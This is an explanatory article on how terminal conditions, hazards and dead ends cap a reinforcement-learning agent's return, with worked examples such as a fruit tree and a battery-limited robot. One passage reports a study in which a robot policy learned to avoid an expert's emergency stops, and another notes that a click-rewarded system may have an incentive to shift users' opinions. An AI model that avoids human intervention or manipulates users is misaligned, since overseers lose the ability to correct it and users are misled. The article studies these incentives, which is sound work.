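# How a terminal condition caps an agent's cumulative reward, and when that gives the agent a reason to keep a resource alive

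## Rewards, returns and episodes that end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can over time. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or an idealised decision-maker, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. Many of the processes in which agents act can end, such as when a battery runs flat, a player loses the last life or a fishery collapses. A terminal condition is any condition that ends the process or stops all further reward, and it therefore limits how much the agent can collect.

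If the agent's actions affect when the terminal condition occurs, this limit can give the agent a reason to delay it. An agent that earns reward only for catching fish may have reason to preserve the stock, even though its reward function (the rule that fixes the reward for each step) contains no term for living fish. It may also have reason to catch everything on the first day. Which course it has reason to take depends on a few quantities that the standard model of sequential decisions defines exactly.

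### States, actions and returns

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the process is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and the process is in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it means the state must include anything from the past that still matters for the future. If a task has a deadline, the state must also include the time remaining. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

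The agent maximises its expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount on the later ones:

$$G_t = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{n}\, R_{t+1+n}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward that comes ten steps later counts about a third as much, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 1$ the same rewards have no finite total, so undiscounted sums generally make sense only for processes that are sure to end.

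The value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state under policy $\pi$. Reward is only what the agent gets now, so a state that gives no reward can still have a high value if it leads to rewards later.

Since the return is just the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

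Here $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In words, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. For the best possible policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

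An agent that knows $v_*$ can act optimally by looking one step ahead. The term $\gamma\, v_*(s')$ captures every long-run effect of an action, including its effect on how soon the process ends.

### The end as a state that pays nothing

These formulas describe processes that run for ever, but many processes stop. The usual way to cover both is with an absorbing state, which the process cannot leave and in which every reward is zero. In *Gymnasium*, which describes a software library of training environments, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call this the typical way to represent the end of an episode, meaning one run of the process from start to stop.

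Treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state that pays zero forever does not change the return. Suppose an episode pays 1 three times and then stops. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, and adding endless zeros leaves it at 2.71. The Bellman equation for the absorbing state is $v = 0 + \gamma v$. For any $\gamma$ below 1 its only solution is $v = 0$, so the state adds nothing to the return.

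To an agent that maximises return, an episode that ends is equivalent to one that continues with no further reward. A robot that loses power for good and one that can roam a warehouse indefinitely with its reward stuck at zero both have a remaining return of zero. The formalism has no separate term for existing or ceasing to exist, and theorists have proved a similar equivalence for idealised universal agents. Ending is therefore worse for the agent than continuing if the remaining return would have been positive, and better if it would have been negative.

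### Endings and time limits

An episode can also stop before the agent reaches an absorbing state. Researchers who train a walking robot in simulation commonly halt each run after a fixed number of steps, say 1,000, and start again somewhere else so that the robot meets a variety of situations. The robot may still be upright and walking when the run stops. Towers and colleagues call an ending that depends on the state reached "termination" and one imposed by a time limit "truncation". OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of their Gymnasium library, did not clearly separate the two.

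The distinction matters because of how agents learn values. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, a typical learner nudges its estimate $\hat v(s)$ towards a target $y$ that itself contains the current estimate for $s'$. The name for this is bootstrapping. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out what the target should be when time limits serve only as a training convenience:

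$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment itself ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out} \end{cases}$$

If a walker earns 1 per step and never falls, every state it passes through has a value of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct target at the cut-off is therefore $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, but a learner that treats the cut-off as a termination uses a target of 1. Because the same posture occurs in the middle of some runs and at the end of others, that learner gets conflicting targets for the same state, and its value estimate ends up between them, which is too low.

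Some tasks, though, do have a real deadline. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, then nothing after step 300 counts, the target at the deadline is just $r$, and the state should include the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem of two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 per step. If the task truly ends after $T$ steps, the best plan is to stay for $T-1$ steps and jump on the last, because the task ends before any penalties occur. If the task continues after $T$ and only the recording stops there, the jump is worth $1 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or −98 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the agent should never jump.

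They also trained three agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and each episode lasted at most three steps.

- An agent that could not see the clock, and took time-outs for endings, always headed for the nearest goal, even with too little time left to reach it.
- An agent that could see the clock went for the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was.
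- An agent that kept bootstrapping at the time-out learned to go for the goal worth 50, which is the right policy if the clock is only a training device.

The same difference appears in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the robot could observe the time remaining and the task really ended after 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, a "photo finish" that would have ended in a fall had the simulation continued. With bootstrapping at time-outs, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The reward function was the same in both cases, but the robots had learned different estimates of the reward that would follow the last recorded step.

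Current software builds the rule in. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast GPU routines for reinforcement learning, uses a successor value of zero at a termination and a supplied continuation value (an estimate of the return if the process continued) at a truncation. Mistakes are still common in robotics. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes "truncation bias", in which an evaluator counts robot runs that timed out as runs that would never have succeeded, and so underrates the policy. Another remedy, from *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), is to let runs continue past the nominal limit until the remaining discounted reward is too small to matter. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted reward left out after $n$ extra steps is at most $100 \times 0.99^n$, which drops below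 1 after about 460 steps.

Confusing termination with truncation can change what a policy learns as well as bias an estimate. In the experiments behind *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop while a robot's policy was being fine-tuned. The researchers tried marking each stop as a true ending while setting the fine-tuning reward to zero throughout. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, but its success rate at the actual task collapsed. Their explanation is that a policy cannot collect the other terms of its objective after the episode ends, so the loss from ending early outweighs everything else. This is a clear case of an ending shaping behaviour with no reward for avoiding it, and it was an unintended result of how the stops were recorded. The researchers fixed it by recording each stop as a truncation, with the next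 state still feeding into the value estimate.

For language models, the right classification is less obvious. Training usually caps the length of an answer, and a model working through a hard mathematics problem may hit the cap in mid-argument. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a system for training such models, reports that punishing cut-off answers adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose marks for length alone. The paper tests leaving those answers out of the training signal and also proposes a graded penalty for excess length. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), however, found benefits in scoring cut-off answers negatively. About 40% of answers hit the limit at the start of one run, and the negative scores led the model to use less text while preserving its ability to scale in later stages. These results need not conflict. Running out of room is a real failure if the model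 will have to finish within the limit once it is in use, but if the limit exists only to save computing time during training, the rest of the answer is just missing data.

### Means and ends

An agent has an instrumental incentive to bring something about when that thing leads to reward but is not itself a source of reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the second case her incentive is instrumental, and it would vanish if vegetables stopped being good for her.

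Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the idea into a formal test. They draw the decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They then ask whether the agent's expected utility would change if some variable $X$ responded to one decision while everything else responded to another. If it would under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the utility. A system that earns utility from clicks, for example, has a path running through its users' opinions, and so may have an incentive to shift them. If every optimal policy changes $X$ but no path leads from $X$ to utility, the change is a side effect and the agent has no incentive on $X$. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram alone cannot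 show how strong an incentive is compared with others, which requires numbers.

Rewarding something directly is different from making it useful for getting reward, and the two designs can produce opposite behaviour. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three states: a common state with reward 0 that is slow to leave, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$ that leads back to the common state. The best policy passes through the stepping stone to the goal. Suppose a designer notices that the stepping stone is valuable and attaches a reward of $M/20$ to it. If the common state is slow enough to leave, an agent that maximises average reward per step will now stay on the stepping stone forever. By the original measure it then earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

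### A fruit tree

Suppose an agent tends a fruit tree that is either alive or dead. While the tree is alive, the agent chooses one of three actions at each step. It can pick the ripe fruit, which earns 1, and the tree then dies during that step with probability $p$, called the hazard. It can strip the tree of all its fruit and wood, which earns $h$ (more than 1) and kills the tree. Or it can water the tree while picking, which lowers the reward from 1 to $1 - c$ and the hazard from $p$ to $q$.

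| Action on a living tree | Reward | Probability that the tree survives the step |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | $1$ | $1 - p$ |
| Strip | $h$ | $0$ |
| Water | $1 - c$ | $1 - q$ |

The agent receives the reward for a step even if the tree dies during that step. A dead tree never recovers and gives no further reward, whatever the agent does. The agent may still be able to move around, but its remaining return is zero, just as if the episode had ended.

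The tree's death is therefore a true ending, but the last page of a hundred-day logbook isn't one if the tree is still standing on day 100. A learner that mistook the last page for the tree's death would conclude that stripping the tree on day 100 has no downside, because it would see no later fruit to lose.

With $V$ for the value of a living tree under the best policy, and 0 for the value of a dead one, the Bellman equation is

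$$V = \max\bigl\{\; 1 + \gamma(1-p)V, \quad h, \quad 1 - c + \gamma(1-q)V \;\bigr\}$$

with the terms in the order pick, strip, water. No entry in the reward column depends on whether the tree survives the step. Survival enters only through the factors in front of $V$, so if watering is ever worth its cost, it is because $1-q$ is larger than $1-p$ and there is enough fruit still to come.

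## How an ending limits the reward an agent can still collect

How much fruit is still to come depends on how long the tree lives. Suppose that no step can pay more than $r$, a positive number, and that the process ends after $T$ steps. The return is then at most

$$B = r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying $B$ by $\gamma$ shifts every term one place along. Subtracting $\gamma B$ from $B$ therefore leaves $r - \gamma^T r$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the closed form. Without discounting, the limit is $rT$.

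An agent that picks from the tree at every step gets $r = 1$ each time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tree that never dies is worth 100. A tree that dies after 50 steps is worth 39.5, because $0.99^{50}$ is about 0.605, and one that dies after 500 steps is worth 99.3. An ending hundreds of steps away removes very little value because discounting gives those later rewards so little weight. Without discounting, the agent would get 50 from the tree that dies after 50 steps and 500 from the one that dies after 500.

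Because $r$ has to be the largest available reward, the limit can be much higher than any return the agent can achieve. If stripping the tree gives a reward of 10, the limit over 50 steps is 395. But the agent can strip the tree only once, so its best return is about 45, from picking 49 times and stripping the tree on the last step.

### A constant chance of ending

Most trees do not die on a known date. If the tree dies with probability $p$ during each step, the chance that it is still alive after $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. Each reward therefore shrinks twice, once for the delay and once for the chance that the tree is no longer there:

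$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n (1-p)^n\, r = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

This is the return of an agent whose tree never dies and whose discount factor is $\gamma(1-p)$ instead of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% chance of the tree dying at each step has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.9801.

| Tree | Expected return at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Expected return without discounting |
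|---|---|---|
| Never dies | 100 | unlimited |
| Dies after exactly 50 steps | 39.5 | 50 |
| Hazard of 1% per step | 50.3 | 100 |
| Hazard of 2% per step | 33.6 | 50 |
| Hazard of 5% per step | 16.8 | 20 |

A tree with a 2% chance of dying at each step lives for 50 steps on average, but a discounting agent values it less than a tree that lives for exactly 50. The extra fruit from trees that live longer than average comes late, so it is discounted too heavily to make up for the fruit lost when other trees die early.

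An agent that does not discount, with a tree whose hazard is 1%, has the same expected return as an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tree that never dies. Discounting and hazard have the same effect on the sum, but the agent may be able to change $p$, while it cannot change $\gamma$.

Hazard usually varies with the state and with what the agent does. Suppose, though, that it never falls below some floor $p > 0$, whatever the policy. The chance of surviving one more step is then at most $1-p$ every time, so the chance of surviving $n$ steps is at most $(1-p)^n$. Without discounting, the expected return is at most

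$$r\,\bigl[1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\bigr] = \frac{r}{p}$$

Skill cannot raise an agent's expected reward above the limit set by hazards it can't prevent. If lightning has a 1% chance of killing a tree at each step, even a perfect gardener can expect at most 100 pickings from that tree.

The floor matters because an undiscounted return can be infinite in expectation even when the process is certain to end. For example, a tree that grows hardier with age might have a hazard of 1/2 in the first step, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to zero, so the tree eventually dies with probability 1. But the expected number of pickings is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, which grows without limit.

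### Hazards that differ between states

Trees often fall ill before they die. Suppose a tree is healthy, ailing or dead, and the agent follows a fixed policy. A healthy tree stays healthy with probability 0.9 and falls ill with probability 0.1. An ailing tree recovers with probability 0.2, stays ill with probability 0.7 and dies with probability 0.1. The matrix $Q$ collects the probabilities of moving between the two living states, with healthy first:

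$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row adds up to 0.9 because the missing 0.1 is the chance of death. The entries of $Q^n$ are the probabilities of being in each living state after $n$ steps, so adding up all the powers gives the expected number of visits to each state before the end:

$$I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 10 \\ 20 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

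This is the geometric series again, with a matrix in place of a number. Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Counting the starting step, a tree that starts healthy spends an average of 30 steps healthy and 10 ailing, while a tree that starts ailing spends an average of 20 steps healthy and 10 ailing.

If a healthy tree yields 1 per step and an ailing tree yields 0.5, the undiscounted returns are 35 and 25. With discounting, every power of $Q$ comes with the same power of $\gamma$. Writing $\mathbf{r}$ for the list of rewards and $\mathbf{v}$ for the list of values, this gives

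$$\mathbf{v} = (I-\gamma Q)^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

or about 25.7 for the healthy tree and 18.2 for the ailing one at $\gamma = 0.99$. The formula is just the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma Q\mathbf{v}$, solved for $\mathbf{v}$. When the tree falls ill the agent's value drops by 7.5, although the illness costs only half a fruit per step. The rest of the loss comes from the illness lasting and from the greater risk of death.

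A healthy tree never dies in the next step, so its hazard has no positive lower bound and the limit $r/p$ does not apply. A looser limit applies if, from every living state and whatever the policy, the process has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of ending within $m$ steps. The undiscounted return is then at most $mr/\varepsilon$. Here the chance of death within two steps is at least 1%, so the limit is 200. This is far above the true value of 35, but it shows that the return is finite and doesn't require inverting a matrix.

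### Deadlines and stocks

Suppose the agent rents the orchard for 100 days. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its return from picking is at most 63.4. Nothing it does to the tree will extend the lease, so it can choose only how to use the 100 days. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, no arrow leads from the agent's decisions to such a deadline, so the agent can have no incentive to control it.

Where the end comes from using up a stock, such as the fish in a lake, the date depends on the policy. One policy may empty the lake in a week and another may never empty it. With $T$ now standing for a random end time under policy $\pi$, the limit becomes

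$$r\,\frac{1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}$$

and the agent can move it if two of its policies lead to different values of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$. Watering moves it in the tree example. If it cuts the hazard from 5% to 1%, the expected return rises from 16.8 to 50.3 before subtracting the cost of the water, and whether the agent waters depends on that cost.

Many tasks have both kinds of limit. A tree with a 1% hazard on a 100-day lease is worth 43.5. Perfect care would reduce the hazard to zero, but could raise the tree's value only to 63.4.

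### States with no reward ahead

So far $T$ has been the time at which the process ends, but reward can become unreachable earlier, while the agent is still acting. A state is a dead end if no policy can obtain any further positive reward from it. Once the agent enters one, it can collect at most zero further reward, however many steps remain. $T$ in the formulas above can therefore be the time when the agent first enters a dead end instead of when the process ends.

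Planning research usually starts from a goal rather than a stream of rewards. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state $s$ with $P^*(s) = 0$, where $P^*(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal from $s$ under any policy. If the goal is the only source of positive reward, this definition agrees with the reward-based one.

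When the possible transitions are known, a backward search finds the whole set:

1. Mark every state in which some action has a chance of earning a positive reward.
2. Mark every state in which some action has a chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new. The states left unmarked are the dead ends.

The search needs at most as many passes as there are states. It considers only whether a transition is possible, not how likely it is, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching reward does not count as a dead end.

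Another method computes $P^*$ itself. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) sets this up as a problem with a cost of −1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, so the dead ends are the states whose best total is 0. Because there is no discounting, an algorithm that starts with too high a guess may never correct it. For example, if a robot is locked in a room and paces between two corners, the Bellman equation holds whenever both corners have the same value, so a starting guess of 1 for both never changes. Kolobov and colleagues add a step that finds and eliminates such traps. Starting from a guess of 0 also works, since the robot's value then rises only if there is a way to the goal.

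### Three units of charge, four moves to go

A delivery robot earns 1 each time it brings a parcel back to its depot, which is also where its charger stands. It works along a corridor, a full battery holds seven units, and each step uses one unit whether or not the robot moves. Suppose it leaves the depot with a full battery and keeps heading outwards:

| Moves outwards | Charge left | Moves back to the charger | Units to spare |
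|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Each move outwards reduces the robot's margin by two units, because it uses one unit of charge and adds one move to the trip back. After three moves the robot can turn round and get back with one unit to spare. After the fourth it has three units left and the charger is four moves away, so it will run flat one move short of the depot. The robot can choose any direction in each of the three remaining steps, but its return will be zero whichever it chooses. An alarm that went off only when the battery was empty would come three steps too late.

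The backward search gives the same answer. It first marks the states where the agent is one move from the depot and has at least one unit of charge, then those where it is two moves away and has at least two units, and so on. When the search stops, the unmarked states are those where the agent has fewer units of charge than moves left to the depot.

If standing still used no charge, the robot could stay in the corridor with three units forever. The process would never end, but the state would still be a dead end. Suppose instead that a customer two moves further out pays immediately. The robot is sure to run out of charge, but it can earn something first, so by the definition above it has not yet reached a dead end.

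A state can also be a dead end for one policy and not for others, a distinction that *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* makes explicit. If the robot's policy is never to turn round, every position in the corridor is a dead end. A position is a dead end for every policy only when the robot has less charge than the distance it has to cover.

### Possible and certain

In a dry corridor, a robot with enough charge will get home if it tries. Now suppose the floor is slippery, and each attempted move fails with probability 0.1, using a unit of charge and leaving the robot where it was. Four moves from the charger, its best chance of getting back depends on its charge as follows:

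| Charge left | Best chance of reaching the charger |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 99.7% |

Only the first row is a dead end. The chance of avoiding a dead end never reaches 100%, no matter how large the battery is, because the robot could always slip once more. Kolobov and colleagues interpret $1-P^*(s)$ as the smallest probability of reaching a dead end, which is 34% for a robot with four units.

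A designer who wants a guarantee needs a stricter search. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, compute the least charge $\ell(s)$ with which an agent in state $s$ is sure to reach a charger. They start with $\ell = \infty$ everywhere and repeat the update

$$\ell(s) \leftarrow \min_a \Bigl[\, C(s,a) + \max_{s'} \ell(s') \Bigr]$$

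where $C(s,a)$ is the charge that action $a$ uses, the maximum runs over every state the action might lead to, and a charger counts as 0. The agent picks the best action and then has to survive the worst outcome. In the dry corridor this gives $\ell = 4$ at a distance of four moves. On the slippery floor it gives $\infty$, since the worst case is an endless run of slips. A second loop strikes out any charger from which the agent cannot be sure of reaching a charger again on a full battery, and then recomputes the rest. Without that loop, the agent might reach a charger only to find itself stranded there.

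Their worked example shows that an agent can avoid running out of a resource and still reach its goal. A vehicle with a capacity of 20 units can travel safely to and from a charger, starting with as little as 2 units, but it never reaches its target on that route. A riskier action uses 5 units and reaches the target half the time. If it fails, the attempt and the trip back to the charger take 10 units in total. The vehicle should therefore try the risky action only when it holds at least 10 units, and recharge otherwise. It then never runs out, and because it can try again after every failure, it reaches the target with probability 1. If an opponent chose the outcome of each attempt, however, the vehicle might never reach the target.

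An agent that maximises expected return will risk a dead end if the expected benefit is large enough. In a dead end, it loses exactly the continuation value it would otherwise have had. With rewards between 0 and $r$, the continuation value is at most $r/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is too. At $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 100. A shortcut with a 1% risk of a dead end therefore lowers expected return by at most 1, and the agent will take it if the expected benefit is greater than that.

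*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that measures time instead of reward. The direct way to a goal takes 10 steps and crosses ice, and half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ steps, so a detour of 20 steps is better. By the same arithmetic, the ice would be the better route if the chance of falling were below 25%. In an episode of 100 steps, that chance would have to be below about 11%, because a fall would waste more time.

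Kolobov and colleagues discuss whether such a trade is right at all. Someone flying to a concert can value missing it at the price of the ticket, and may sensibly choose a cheap flight with a risky connection. For climbers on Everest, no finite penalty for a dead end seems right, so they propose first maximising the probability of reaching the goal and only then minimising the cost. They also show that the two approaches pick the same policies if the penalty is high enough. A discounted sum of bounded rewards always gives a dead end a finite penalty, so a designer who thinks no finite penalty is right has to change the objective.

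### Finding dead ends by experience

A backward search needs a full list of possible transitions, which a learning agent usually lacks. The agent has to discover dead ends from experience, which can be misleading. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) study tasks where dead ends are common and the first reward is far away, and call the resulting difficulty the bridge effect. Suppose one of three moves at each step takes the agent along a narrow bridge and the other two send it over the edge. An agent that moves at random will cross a ten-step bridge about once in 59,000 attempts. When it falls, it may keep falling for many steps before the episode ends, choosing actions that no longer make any difference.

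To address this, Fatemi and colleagues learn a second value function that measures only danger. Its reward is −1 for reaching a bad terminal state and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. In a dead end, even the best policy is certain to get −1, so a value of exactly −1 identifies one. Discounting would make a long fall look safer than a short one. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for a 20-step fall would count for only about −0.12 when the agent stepped off the bridge.

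The danger values then limit how the agent explores. A patent application by two of the paper's authors, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the condition. If an action leads to a dead end with probability of at least $1-\lambda$, the agent should choose it with probability of at most $\lambda$. They prove that a policy $\eta$ meets this condition if

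$$\eta(s,a) \le 1 + q_e^*(s,a)$$

where $q_e^*(s,a)$ is the best danger value obtainable after action $a$ in state $s$. An action that is certain to be fatal has a danger value of −1, so the agent never chooses it. To start with, all the estimates are 0 and the agent explores at random. Once it has half learned that two of the three moves on the bridge are fatal, with estimates of −0.5 each, it picks the safe one half the time instead of a third.

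Their formal definition of a dead end is narrower than the one used for the tree. It requires that no transition into the state earns a positive reward, that no reward follows, and that a bad terminal state follows within a bounded number of steps. A stripped tree would not qualify, because the agent earns a reward by stripping it. The restriction makes sense for their purpose, since a rule that kept the agent out of all states like this could also keep it from earning the reward for entering them.

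How well an agent estimates the danger of a dead end depends on how often it has experienced dead ends. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), each step carries a penalty of 1, so being stuck forever carries a total discounted penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The learned policies failed on larger versions of a puzzle about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, even though their features were enough to detect the dead ends. When the researchers computed the values exactly instead of estimating them from samples, the policy solved every test case. They concluded that the learners had probably not visited dead ends often enough.

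### Dead ends in intensive care

In medicine, nobody may explore dead ends on purpose, so researchers have to look for them in old patient records. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever the treatment, and a rescue state as one from which some sequence of treatments leads to recovery with probability 1. Many patients are in neither state. The researchers trained one network to estimate the lowest achievable probability of death and another to estimate the highest achievable probability of recovery.

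They first tested the method on Life-Gate, a small gridworld where an agent that strays into one region drifts to a "death gate" after a random number of steps, whatever it does. The learned values identified nearly all of that region, with a few errors where training was incomplete. They then applied the method to the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. In the held-out test set, their stricter warning level flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being on a path to unavoidable death as early as 48 hours beforehand.

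These figures are better evidence of high risk than of true dead ends. In theory a dead end has a danger value of −1, but the stricter warning level was −0.25, together with an estimated chance of recovery no higher than 0.75. The researchers chose these thresholds to keep errors low, and they warn against reading the flags as mathematical dead ends. Old records also can't show what would have happened to a patient under a treatment that no doctor tried.

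A follow-up paper, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023), estimates the full distribution of outcomes and uses the average of the worst ones. This gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and detected 20% more cases. Some of that gain is automatic, because the average of the worst outcomes can never be higher than the average of all of them, so it triggers a warning sooner at the same threshold.

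### Dead ends that nobody announces

Current AI agents can miss dead ends even in games with simple rules. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzles played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one puzzle, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving the screws that hold them into empty holes. A player who fills the last hole without freeing a board has lost the level, but the game does not show this and rejects every later move. Agents reached this deadlock in 173 of 439 attempts. In one set of retries, agents with one free hole left filled it and lost about three quarters of the time.

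The researchers then restored 24 lost boards and let the model GPT-5.6-Sol play on. In two thirds of the runs it blamed the rejected moves on errors such as missed clicks, and it recovered in only 8 runs. When the researchers added one true sentence saying that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23. But across the models and conditions tested, none of the 153 continuations from a lost board finished the level, and in most of those that recovered after a hint, the model built another dead end.

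This weakness is specific to one kind of problem, since the strongest agent, GPT-6-Astra, completed 91.7% of the benchmark's objectives. Getting stuck also doesn't by itself separate agents from people. The human player deadlocked in 52 of 69 attempts, a higher rate than the agents, and still finished every level by restarting with a better plan. Whether a board is a dead end depends on the actions available, because a player who can only move screws cannot recover from a deadlock, while one who can restart loses only time.

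### When the end has become inevitable

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial agents should face the risk of breaking down for good, as living things do. They call an agent's integrity compromised once no policy can keep it from entering a terminal state. By this definition, the integrity of the robot with three units of charge and four moves to go is compromised, although its motors and sensors still work perfectly.

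Taken literally, the definition is too broad. If the hazard always stays above some positive minimum, the agent will eventually reach a terminal state with probability 1, so its integrity counts as compromised from the start. The concept needs a time horizon, which Christov-Moore and colleagues supply by defining an agent's health as its likelihood of keeping its integrity over a given period. The tree's chance of surviving the next 50 steps is 61% at a hazard of 1% per step and 8% at a hazard of 5%, although it is certain to die eventually in both cases.

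An inevitable ending also differs from a dead end in that the agent's actions can still affect its return. For example, a robot that is certain to run flat in three steps can still increase its return by making a delivery to a paying customer two moves away.

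## Rewards paid only while a condition holds

In the orchard, nature decides when the reward stops, because a dead tree bears no fruit. A designer can create the same dependence on purpose by paying an agent for one thing only while something else is true. Such a gated reward has the form

$$R_{t+1} = \mathbb{1}[C_t]\, f(S_t, A_t)$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary reward, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[C_t]$ is 1 if the condition $C$ holds at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The reward and the condition can be unrelated. For example, a designer could reward a robot for packing crates only while a tree is in leaf, even though the robot could pack just as well without the tree.

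### A tree outside the packing shed

Suppose a robot packs fruit that arrives by lorry, and a tree stands outside the shed. The robot normally packs one crate per step for a reward of 1, and the tree wilts with probability 0.05 in each of these steps. The robot can instead divert the tree's water to its washing line and pack $h$ crates in that step, but then the tree is sure to wilt. Once the tree has wilted, the robot can spend a step watering it instead of packing, which revives it half the time.

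The designer could link the reward to the tree in four ways:

- The episode ends when the tree wilts.
- Crates earn nothing while the tree is wilted, but count again once it recovers.
- Crates always earn 1, and the robot gets a fixed bonus of 1 for every step that starts with the tree in leaf.
- The gate is graded. In every step that starts with a wilted tree, the robot has a 20% chance of losing the reward for that step and for all later ones.

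The values follow from the Bellman equation. When crates earn nothing until the tree recovers, for example, the value $V$ with the tree in leaf and the value $W$ with the tree wilted satisfy

$$V = 1 + \gamma(0.95\,V + 0.05\,W), \qquad W = 0 + \gamma(0.5\,V + 0.5\,W)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this gives $V = 91.1$ and $W = 89.3$. Diverting the water earns $h$ and leaves a wilted tree, so it is worthwhile if $h + \gamma W > V$, or $h > 2.7$. The same steps give the rest of the table.

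| Design | Value, tree in leaf | Value, tree wilted | Crates needed to make diverting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends | 16.8 | 0 | more than 16.8 |
| Zero reward until recovery | 91.1 | 89.3 | more than 2.7 |
| Fixed bonus of 1 | 182.1 | 178.5 | more than 4.4 |
| Graded gate, 20% | 37.0 | 24.2 | more than 13.0 |

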